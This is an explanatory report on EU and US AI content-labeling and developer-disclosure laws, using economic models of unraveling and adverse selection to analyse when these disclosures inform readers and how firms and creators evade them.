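# When AI disclosure and labeling rules inform, and when the worst actors opt out

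## What AI disclosure rules require and what it means for them to inform

AI disclosure rules are laws, codes and platform policies that require someone to reveal a fact about an AI product, the firm that built it, or content it produced. The main ones in the European Union and the United States date from 2024 to 2026, and several took effect only in the second half of 2026. There are two kinds. Content rules require a notice or a hidden mark on images, video, sound or text that AI made or altered. Document rules require a developer to publish what went into its models, which tests it ran and what risks it found. In this report, a reader is anyone who acts on either kind of disclosure, whether a viewer, a buyer, an investor, a journalist or a regulator.

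Content rules require labels on AI-generated media. If someone generates a fake video of a finance minister announcing that the banks will close on Monday, the label is meant to let a viewer who is about to empty a savings account know that the video was made with AI. Document rules require companies to publish information about their models, such as safety test results. If a company releases a model capable enough to help plan a cyberattack, those documents are meant to inform a hospital considering buying it and a regulator who wants to know what the company found.

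A missing label is harder to interpret than a missing report. A viewer who sees no label cannot tell whether a camera recorded the scene, whether the maker broke a rule, or whether no rule applied to the maker. A regulator who finds no report on a company's website, however, knows whose report is missing.

### Labels and marks on content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the EU market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must put a machine-readable mark in the output, meaning a watermark or metadata that software can use to identify a file's origin. Deployers must add a content label, a notice that people can see or hear, to deepfakes and to AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's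 hidden mark because, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be able to notice the label without any tool, no later than when they first encounter the content.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include things that could plausibly exist. The exceptions are fairly wide too. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work for its audience. Text needs no label if a human has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The marking duty does not cover standard editing, such as spell-checking or minor cropping.

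For the minister's video, the most important exception is personal, non-professional use, which the Act does not cover. The Commission gives the example of a person who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media. If the maker of the video acted out of malice or boredom and earns no regular income from such clips, they do not have to label it. Article 50 then applies only to the provider of the generator, which must still add the hidden mark.

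Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that this grace period is over. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. National authorities handle most of the enforcement.

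Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not name a technique. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, specifies techniques. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's side-by-side guide, sets out the details. For images, audio and video that go online, the code requires both digitally signed metadata attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark inside the content, since a screenshot loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. Plain text in a chat window has no file to carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Providers must also offer a free detector, though for plain text they may restrict it to verified experts such as journalists and researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable.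 Deployers show an icon with the letters "AI" or an equivalent label. In a video, it appears at the start, at regular intervals and after interruptions.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and the European Commission counted 266 signatories by mid-November 2026. Signatories get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that a firm that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 50, must demonstrate compliance in some other way, and may face more requests for information.

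California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and the legislature rewrote it within two months. The original act covered only generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer users a visible label. SB 1000, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which took effect immediately, removed both the threshold and the visible label requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Anyone who produces a generator publicly accessible in California must now embed a hidden mark in its images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. Text is exempt. The bill, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires the mark to include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must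 be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

California therefore has no general duty to show the viewer anything. Large platforms must start displaying the hidden data in 2027, and until then viewers have to look for it themselves. Each provider must offer a free checking tool, but the tool only has to recognise that provider's own output, so a viewer who does not know which generator made the minister's video may have to try several. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found no public detector at seven of thirteen large providers. The legislature probably gave up the visible label because, according to the bill's findings, people lose trust in the stated origin of a piece of content, and in the authenticity of any person or institution it shows, when the visible and hidden information about it conflict.

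The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If courts treat a missing mark as one continuing violation, a year without the mark would cost about $1.8 million.

### Documents from developers

The EU's documentation rules make little information public. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie many products, to publish a summary of the content used to train those models. Most other documentation goes to the EU's AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model. The public can learn something about a model's training data from the summary, but almost nothing about its dangers.

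American states have focused on the dangers of AI. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, those who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release such a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report covers fairly routine matters such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and limiting severe risks from their models. Their transparency reports must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion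 in damage.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, a prohibited false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The last of these is unusual because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. But the company decides what to promise, so a careless developer can publish modest commitments and keep them all. The fine is also small for the firms it targets, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

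New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely resembles SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the legislature first defined large developers by their spending on computing power, then replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the penalties to a tenth of their original level. The Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month, explains that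 the law's new element is a yearly independent audit, which means someone other than the developer checks the developer's account.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must show | Start, and highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators; professional users | Hidden mark on output; visible label on deepfakes and on unreviewed public-interest text | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by older systems); €15 million or 3% of turnover |
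| EU code of practice | Those who sign | Signed metadata plus watermark; free detector; icon or equivalent label | June 2026; no penalty of its own |
| California AI Transparency Act | Anyone whose generator is publicly accessible in the state | Hidden mark on images, video and audio; free checking tool | 2 August 2026, wider since 30 September; $5,000 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 (2027 for older models); €15 million or 3% of turnover |
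| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report; from large developers also a safety framework and risk assessments | January 2026; $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two tiers | Similar to SB 53 | 1 January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

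### What it means to inform

All of these rules can produce a lot of paperwork and metadata without telling anyone anything useful. A rule informs when readers who see a disclosure, or see that there is none, end up with a more accurate belief about what they care about. Compliance is therefore not enough, and it is not strictly necessary either, because a missing disclosure can inform readers who know how to interpret it.

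Most content rules disclose a file's origin, such as which generator made it and when, but readers usually care about harm, such as whether a video is deceptive or a model is unsafe. Origin doesn't determine harm, since an AI-made cartoon of a dancing cat deceives nobody, while genuine footage of an old riot deceives many people once someone captions it as yesterday's. Every item in California's hidden mark is about origin. The EU's deepfake label is closer to harm because the legal definition of a deepfake includes a false appearance of authenticity, although the icon itself only reads "AI". Among the document rules, the EU's training summary is also about origin, while the risk assessments under SB 53 are about harm.

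Economists say that safe and unsafe actors separate under a rule if they end up looking different to readers, and pool if they look the same. If ten developers publish nearly identical safety frameworks and two of them are reckless, a reader who thought each had a one-in-five chance of being reckless still thinks so afterwards. The developers have pooled, and the rule has not informed anyone, even though all ten complied.

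Partial separation is the more common case. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 videos are made with AI and 60 with a camera, and that eight of the AI videos and two of the camera videos are deceptive. The Brier score is one way to score a reader's beliefs about them. It is the average squared difference between the probability the reader assigns to a video being deceptive and the outcome (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

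| Situation | Belief that a labeled video is deceptive | Belief that an unlabeled video is deceptive | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels exist | n/a | 10% | 0.090 |
| Every AI video carries a label | 20% | 3.3% | 0.083 |
| Deceivers omit the label, and readers know it | 0% | 14.7% | 0.085 |
| Deceivers omit the label, and readers assume full compliance | 20% | 3.3% | 0.107 |

Even perfect origin labels cut the error by only about 7%, because most AI videos are harmless and a few camera videos are not. When deceivers stop labeling, viewers who understand this still learn something, but the label now marks honest users of AI, and the unlabeled videos are the ones to suspect. The last row is worrying because viewers who take the labels at face value do worse than they would with no labels. They distrust 32 honest videos and become less suspicious of ten deceptive ones. The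 size of these effects depends on the numbers I chose, but the last row being worse than the first requires only that deceivers skip the label and viewers don't allow for it.

The unlabeled group in this example went from 2 deceptive videos in 60 to 10 in 68 purely because of who joined it. This is adverse selection, in which a group gets worse on average because of who chooses to enter or leave. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the classic account, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good, worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the owner, and half are lemons, worth $5,000 to a buyer and $4,000 to the owner. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average, $7,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they withdraw. Buyers realize that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $5,000. Good cars go unsold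 even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

### Three ways of opting out

The deceivers in the table were subject to the rule and used the simplest method of evading it, which is not to disclose. A developer that releases a frontier model with no transparency report does the same. What people can infer from a missing disclosure depends on who else has not disclosed. The developer stands out because it is one of a handful of well-known firms, but an unlabeled deepfake does not stand out among millions of camera videos that need no label.

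A false statement does more damage than silence, because it moves the actor into the group that readers trust. A developer might describe tests that it never ran. A provider might pass off its generator as assistive technology for disabled people, which California exempts until 2029. SB 1000 sets a $50,000 penalty for that lie, ten times the ordinary one. SB 53 also prohibits false statements, but the California Assembly's analysis notes an exemption for those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption protects honest mistakes, but it also means that an enforcer must prove more than an error in a published risk assessment. Silence and false statements are both forms of concealment, in which an actor covered by the rule breaks it.

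Exit means moving oneself, or the regulated activity, outside a rule's scope, often without breaking any law. A person can download an openly released generator, strip out the code that adds the mark, and run it at home. SB 1000 covers part of this. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking must cut the licensee off or send a formal notice within 72 hours, but the provider has no duty to check whether licensees have done so. A developer can exit less visibly by keeping its strongest model for internal use, since the duty to publish a transparency report arises on release. SB 53 partly covers internal models, but summaries of their risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, so they don't inform the public.

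The private maker of the minister's video fits none of these descriptions, at least in Europe. Article 50 never applied to that person, who therefore had no disclosure duty to violate and no need to leave its scope.

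## Why silence should expose the worst firms, and the premises this needs

Some markets don't need mandatory disclosure, because sellers of good products reveal their quality voluntarily and buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. Two papers from 1981 made this argument precise. If it held for AI, a reckless developer would gain nothing from silence, and a law would only have to stop it from lying.

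### How unraveling works

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a single seller of a new product that deals with each customer only once, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. The seller may say as much or as little as it likes, as long as nothing it says is false. In his example, a closed box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six apples", the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty.

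Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. Milgrom's salesman can hide any data but can't misreport it, perhaps because a product demonstration would expose a lie or a truth-in-advertising law would punish one. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman then does best to show everything.

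Suppose six AI developers have each run the same safety test and scored 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Readers know the six scores but not which developer got which. They value a developer that publishes its score at that score, and a silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones. This value could be the price a customer will pay or how much a regulator trusts the developer. Publishing costs nothing, and nobody can lie.

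| Silent developers | What readers think a silent developer is worth | Who then gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 50 | 60, 80 and 100 |
| 0, 20 and 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 and 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

The developer with a score of 40 at first prefers to stay silent, because readers assume a silent developer scores 50 on average. Once the top three have published, readers lower that assumption to 20, so the developer with 40 publishes too, followed by the developer with 20. Only the developer with 0 is still silent, so readers know its score as surely as if it had published.

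The rounds are just a way to calculate the result. Developers and readers who think it through can go straight to the last row, because a group with different scores can't all stay silent. Readers value each silent member at the group's average score, and the best member's score is above that average, so the best member always does better by disclosing.

Economists call this process unraveling. It is adverse selection, as in Akerlof's market for lemons, except that the good sellers leave the silent group because they can prove their quality. The silent group gets worse, but unlike in Akerlof's market, the sorting helps readers.

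Grossman asked whether governments should require disclosure at all, and the only law his argument requires is one against lying. In their research survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) spell out the implication that a costly mandate is inefficient and unnecessary. By this reasoning, the useful part of California's SB 53 would be its ban on false statements, and its duty to publish would be redundant.

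Real sellers disclose less than the unraveling result predicts. Hospitals did not voluntarily publish death rates adjusted for how sick their patients were, nor did public schools publish their standardized test scores. Restaurants usually did not show their hygiene reports until regulators required it. Dranove and Jin list eight premises behind the result, several of them strong, and if any one fails, some sellers can have a reason to stay silent. The example of the six developers can show how much the main failures matter.

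### If disclosure costs something

Suppose publishing costs each developer 15, in the same units as the scores. The cost might include staff time and legal review, or the loss from telling competitors how a model works. A developer now publishes only if its score minus 15 is more than the value readers place on a silent developer. When all six are silent, that value is 50, so only the developers scoring 80 and 100 publish. The other four average 30, so the developer scoring 60 publishes and keeps 45. The remaining three average 20, so the developer scoring 40 publishes and keeps 25. The last two, scoring 0 and 20, average 10. The developer scoring 20 would keep only 5 by publishing, so both stay silent.

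Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that a cost of disclosure produces a threshold of this kind in a large market, where only sellers above a certain quality disclose. Robert Verrecchia found the same pattern in 1983 for managers who worry that what they tell investors will also help their competitors. Hospitals seem to fit the pattern too, since Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked ones often advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet.

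The stopping point in the example also depends on what readers first assume about silence. If they had treated silence as worth 0 from the start, the firm at 20 would have gained 5 by publishing, and only the firm at 0 would have stayed silent. Both outcomes are stable, so with a moderate cost, readers who are more suspicious to begin with can end up learning more.

Silence is weaker evidence against a firm that would find disclosure expensive. A ten-person startup that would have to take two people off other work to write a safety report might stay silent even if its score were fairly good. A company with billions in revenue can't plausibly claim that the report is too expensive to write.

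### If readers can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose

Grossman's apple buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Ronald Dye's 1985 model dropped this premise. In his model, some sellers have information about their product and others have none, and buyers can't tell them apart.

Suppose there are also three developers that have never run the safety test, and that readers can't distinguish them from the other six. An untested developer has an expected score of 50. When all nine are silent, readers value each at 50, so the developers that scored 60, 80 and 100 publish. The other six average 35, so the one that scored 40 publishes too. The remaining five average 34, so the one that scored 20 has no reason to publish. Readers value all five at 34, which is too high for the developers that scored 0 and 20 and too low for the untested developers, whose expected score is 50.

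Most unlabeled content is in this position, because people who film with a camera have no AI use to disclose. So readers learned little from a missing label in the earlier example of 100 videos, even when they knew every deceiver skipped it. Frontier developers' silence is harder to explain innocently, because everybody knows they test their models.

Milgrom's result requires that the decision-maker can detect any withholding, but readers may not know which tests developers run. A hospital administrator who has never heard of a particular cyberattack test won't notice that a developer's safety report leaves it out, and so can't treat the omission with extreme skepticism.

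Testers can add to the uncertainty. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a for-profit certifier that offers its services to a seller. The certifier earns most from a design that reproduces Dye's situation, in which only a fraction of sellers acquire information and disclosure is partial. A regulator seeking the most transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would get certified and readers would learn more overall. For AI, this suggests that readers could learn more from a crude test that every developer takes than from a precise one that only a few take.

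### If nobody can check the claim

Grossman contrasts a diamond seller who states a weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor who claims to be the world's best ulcer doctor. If a safety score is as hard to check as the doctor's claim, all six developers can announce 100. Readers then learn nothing from the announcements and go back to estimating 50 for each developer.

A seller in this position may still be able to offer a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and good cars break down less often. Grossman shows that a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that its offer is a bad deal for buyers. Buyers dislike risk, so the best arrangement for both sides is a full warranty at the highest price buyers will accept. A seller would offer less only if it gained by doing so, and that gain would have to leave buyers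 worse off than not buying, so buyers who understand this refuse the offer.

Warranties probably couldn't do this job for severe AI risks. A warranty is worth no more than the seller can pay, and a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it could cost a developer at the law's revenue threshold more than two years' revenue.

Outside certifiers can check claims on readers' behalf, but they need a reason to do it properly. Dranove and Jin describe Benjamin Edelman's 2006 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy. Edelman found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, and he attributed this to TRUSTe issuing certificates without much verification. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a motive to rate generously. Some smog inspectors have a similar motive to pass cars that should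 fail, because easy passes bring customers back. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously.

Ratings from honest certifiers can still mislead readers if sellers choose which ones to publish. Suppose three evaluators make unbiased but noisy estimates of the developer that scores 40, and get 25, 40 and 55. If the developer can publish whichever it likes, readers see only the 55. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that this kind of selection can bias published ratings even when no rating agency is biased. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could have the same problem if a developer could commission several auditors and publish only the most favorable report.

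### If readers don't distrust silence

Unraveling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose half of them always value a silent developer at 50, while the other half reason correctly. The developers at 60, 80 and 100 publish as before. The remaining three average 20, so careful readers value silence at 20, naive readers value it at 50, and a silent developer gets 35 on average. The developer at 40 therefore publishes. The last two average 10, so careful readers now value silence at 10 while naive readers still value it at 50. A silent developer gets 30 on average, so the developer at 20 stays silent.

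The firm at 20 stays silent once slightly more than a quarter of readers are naive, and the firm at 40 does too once more than two thirds are. More firms can stay silent when two premises fail together. If half of readers are naive and disclosure costs 15, the firms at 0, 20 and 40 all stay silent, and readers value them at 35 on average.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this premise in the laboratory. In their game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or withhold it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. The design ruled out the other explanations for silence, because showing the number was free, receivers knew that senders had seen it, and senders could not lie about it. In theory, senders should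 therefore have shown every number except perhaps a 1, and a receiver who saw nothing should have guessed 1.

Senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. When the researchers asked senders what they expected receivers to do, the answers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much senders withheld. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about a missing number, and senders with low numbers withheld them because they correctly expected this.

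A later paper, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, explains the receivers' error by arguing that they partly ignore the link between what a sender knows and what the sender chooses to show. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not skeptical enough when they had no repeated feedback. Buyers of an AI model are in a similar position, because they may wait years for the rare failure that a missing test result would have warned them about, whereas someone who buys a box of oranges finds out that evening whether it was short.

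A laboratory game leaves out some of the help real readers get, such as journalists and competitors pointing out who hasn't published. Governments can point this out too. A column on VoxEU, a policy site run by economists, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. One cheap way would be a public list of the firms that have not disclosed, which would also help meet Milgrom's requirement that readers notice the omission. This only works where someone can count the firms, so it wouldn't work for video labels, because nobody can list the people who left them off.

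### Good firms that keep quiet

Every silent developer in the six-developer example is a bad one, but assuming the same of all silent firms would misjudge some of them. Dranove and Jin describe a study of health maintenance organizations, American insurers that cover care from a set network of doctors. Only about half of them voluntarily disclosed their quality through the national body that accredits health plans. Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason the rest stayed silent, because some plans reported their data and then told the accreditor not to publish it under their names. Plans that allowed publication had better quality on average, but some silent plans were better than some that disclosed.

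Competition may explain part of this. Simon Board showed in 2008 that two rival sellers may both stay silent even when disclosure is free, because clear information about quality can intensify price competition and cost them more than looking inferior would. Other good firms may have less to gain from disclosure because they already have a strong reputation or, like a full hospital, don't need more customers. Some firms also worry that publishing a good result this year may oblige them to publish a worse one next year.

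Unraveling assumes that customers already know the range of quality on offer, but a disclosure can change their view of that range. A whole industry may therefore prefer that customers not think about the subject. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. An AI developer with the safest model in its field could reason the same way. If it advertises that its model is half as likely as its competitors' to help someone build a weapon, some customers will learn for the first time that any model might help with this.

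### What a mandate adds

What readers gain from a disclosure mandate depends on why firms were silent before it. The table shows what happens to the two holdouts if a law requires them to publish and both comply.

| Why the 0 and the 20 were silent | Value of each before | Change for the 0 | Change for the 20 | Change for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs 15 | 10 | −10 | +10 | None |
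| Three untested developers give cover | 34 | −34 | −14 | +16 for each untested developer |
| Half of readers are naive | 30 | −30 | −10 | Naive readers stop overvaluing both |

When developers stay silent because of cost, readers' guesses are already right on average. The mandate moves 10 from one developer to the other and makes each spend 15 on disclosure. This is why, as Dranove and Jin report, Jovanovic found mandatory disclosure socially excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. The finding is less compelling where readers can use the information to do more than pay a different price. A hospital that learns its supplier scored 0, not the 10 it had assumed, might refuse to connect the model to patient records. That could make people who never bought the model safer, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

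When bad developers can hide among untested ones, the law's gains and losses also cancel out, but they go to the right developers, because readers no longer value the untested ones less because of the bad ones. If the law binds only developers that have results, though, the developer at 0 can claim that it never ran the test. Readers who trust the law will then value that developer at 50, up from 34 with no law. A regulator therefore has to be able to find out who tested. The next section covers detection and penalties.

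The case for a mandate is strongest when readers are naive. A mandate then hurts only the two holdouts, and the 40 points they lose between them are exactly what readers had been overpaying. Dranove and Jin find that many theoretical papers support mandates when readers are naive, competition is imperfect or customers have different tastes, on the grounds that mandates can promote competition and benefit consumers, often at the expense of profits.

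Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied a mandate of this kind in the salad dressing market. The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition labels, previously voluntary, mandatory for most foods. Mathios combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and the majority of the higher-fat dressings did not, so a shopper who saw no label could infer that the dressing was not low in fat. But unraveling was only partial. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and shoppers could not tell a fairly fatty one from the fattest. After the law, the dressings with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales.

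We can't tell from that loss which premise had failed, because the worst product loses in every row of the table. Cost probably wasn't the reason, since Mathios describes disclosure in this market as cheap and credible. Ignorance probably wasn't either, because a manufacturer can easily find out how much fat is in its own recipe. Most likely, many shoppers had not drawn the right conclusion from a missing label. But the law was national, so a general turn away from fatty food in the same years could account for some of the fall.

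### When a duty to publish results discourages testing

So far the developers have run their tests before deciding what to say. Suppose instead that a developer hasn't tested yet and knows only that each of the six scores is equally likely. The test costs 5. If the law makes it publish whatever it finds, testing gives it 50 on average, minus the 5 for the test, which leaves 45. It chooses not to test, because readers then value it at 50, trusting that it would have published any result.

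Without the law, the developer could keep a bad result to itself. If readers think that nobody tests, it would publish a 60, 80 or 100 and stay silent about anything lower, passing for an untested developer worth 50. That gives it 65 on average, or 60 after paying for the test, so testing is worthwhile. Other developers reason the same way, and readers eventually realize that silence means a bad result. The ordinary unraveling argument then applies, so every developer tests and only those that score 0 stay silent.

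Without the mandate, developers average 45 each after paying for the test, compared with 50 under the mandate. The law was supposed to expose them, but it leaves them better off and readers with no information. The result holds for any test that costs less than 15. Above that, no developer has a reason to start testing when the others don't.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite argued in 1985 that requiring firms to disclose test results can discourage them from testing, and Steven Shavell developed the argument in 1994. Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose everything they found. The damage is larger than the example suggests, because developers also need test results to find and fix flaws.

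One remedy is to require firms to run the test as well as publish the result. This works for fat content, where a regulator can say exactly what to measure. It's harder for frontier AI, where new tests appear constantly and the developers know the most about what to look for. Under SB 53, large developers write the frameworks that their own risk assessments follow, so a developer that expects a test to go badly has some room to leave it out.

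Polinsky and Shavell compared mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks in a 2012 paper. For a given amount of information, consumers are better off when firms have to disclose it. But firms gather more information when they can stay silent about bad news, and this can make voluntary disclosure the better rule overall. The same is true if firms pay for harm only when they were negligent. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference, because the firm bears the cost of the risk either way and gains nothing by hiding it.

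## When those who could hide AI use choose to disclose it

So far, developers have obeyed every law that required them to publish. But many people covered by AI disclosure rules, especially those who post AI images and videos, could break the rules without anyone noticing, so they can choose whether to comply. Someone who cares only about money or reach will disclose if the compliance condition holds, meaning that the loss from carrying a label is smaller than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss from being caught, including both the penalty and the lost trust.

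Suppose a travel channel earns $1,000 from a video that passes as camera footage and $700 from the same video with an AI label, so the label costs $300. If the platform catches 30% of unlabeled AI videos, and getting caught would cost the channel $800 in reach and followers, hiding costs $240 on average, so the channel hides its use of AI. If the platform catches 40%, hiding costs $320 and the channel adds the label.

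Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derived a general version for people who report their own harmful acts, as firms often do under environmental rules. People report if the sanction for reporting is no higher than the probability of detection times the sanction for staying silent. An authority that sets the reporting sanction equal to that product deters as many harmful acts as before and saves money because it no longer has to investigate people who confess.

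An environmental agency can decide how lightly to treat a firm that reports a spill, but audiences decide how to treat someone who discloses using AI, and they often penalize that person. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after such a disclosure.

If nobody can detect hidden AI use, the condition for disclosure isn't met for anyone a label would hurt, even slightly. Academic publishing is close to this situation. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) studied how researchers report AI use in their papers. Participants often described disclosure as an honor system, and editors and reviewers said they mostly have to take authors at their word. One participant would mention AI only if its role had been substantial.

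### The choice between disclosing and concealing

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) builds the compliance condition into a model of a platform such as YouTube or Facebook. Each creator makes one piece of content, and the platform takes a share of the content's earnings. The platform requires creators to label AI work, runs an imperfect detector, and chooses a penalty for those it catches hiding AI use.

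| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Quality of AI work, where human work is 1 | 1 |
| f | Fraction of that value an audience keeps when it sees an AI label | 0 to 1, depending on the creator |
| β | Chance that the detector classifies an item correctly | 0.6 |
| k | Trust factor: the fraction of the remaining value an audience keeps if the platform exposes hidden AI use | 0.8 |
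| p | Penalty for hiding AI use, in the same units as v | Varies |
| r | Platform's commission | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of making the work by hand | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost of using AI, as a fraction of c | 0.5 |

Each creator knows f and picks one of three strategies.

| Strategy | Creator's payoff |
|---|---|
| Make the work by hand | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − r)fv − δc |
| Use AI and conceal it | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc |

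A creator who conceals AI use goes undetected with probability 1 − β and earns the full value v, because viewers in the model don't mark down unlabeled work. With probability β, the detector catches the creator, and then viewers apply both discounts and the platform imposes the penalty.

Commission and production cost are the same for both AI strategies, so they don't affect the choice between disclosing and concealing. A creator discloses if fv is at least β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v. Solving for f gives the cutoff:

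f ≥ [(1 − β)v − βp] / [(1 − βk)v]

With the values in the table, the cutoff is (0.4 − 0.6p) / 0.52. With no penalty, creators who use AI conceal it unless their audiences keep at least 77% of their valuation of labeled work. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the cutoff to 54%, and a penalty of about 0.67 ends concealment.

This example uses three invented creators. Once people know the work is AI, an animator's fans hardly mind and value it 10% less, a travel photographer's followers value it 40% less, and a faker's work is worthless. The payoffs leave out commission and production cost.

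| Creator | Disclose | Conceal, no penalty | Conceal, penalty 0.2 | Conceal, penalty 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animator (f = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Photographer (f = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Faker (f = 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0 |

The animator labels even without a penalty, and a modest penalty is enough to persuade the photographer. The faker is the hardest to persuade. The faker's work has no value once labeled, so losing trust is no threat and only the penalty can deter hiding. It must be at least (1 − β)/β times the value of the post, where β is the share of AI work the detector catches. That is 0.67 times the value when the detector catches 60%, 2.3 times when it catches 30%, and nine times when it catches 10%. Wu and colleagues consider only detectors that are right more than half the time, but the same formula applies below that.

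Better detection can replace penalties. If the detector were 90% accurate, the cutoff would be 36% with no penalty. A fixed penalty becomes less effective as AI gets better, because creators have more to gain from hiding their use of it. If AI quality doubled to 2, a penalty of 0.2 would lower the cutoff only to 65%.

Creators can also make the work by hand, so concealment is easier to stop. With the costs in the table, creators whose work would keep less than 64% of its value to the audience after disclosure earn more by hand than by using AI and disclosing it. The platform therefore only has to deter concealment among creators above that threshold. A penalty of 0.11 is enough, and under it the photographer would go back to using a camera.

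### How platforms change the cost of hiding and of labeling

Meta raised the penalty for failing to label AI content on 2 December 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Facebook and Instagram now require labels on realistic AI images, video and audio. The platforms limit the reach of unlabeled items they detect and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. In earlier guidance, Meta warned only that there "may be penalties" and did not require labels on images.

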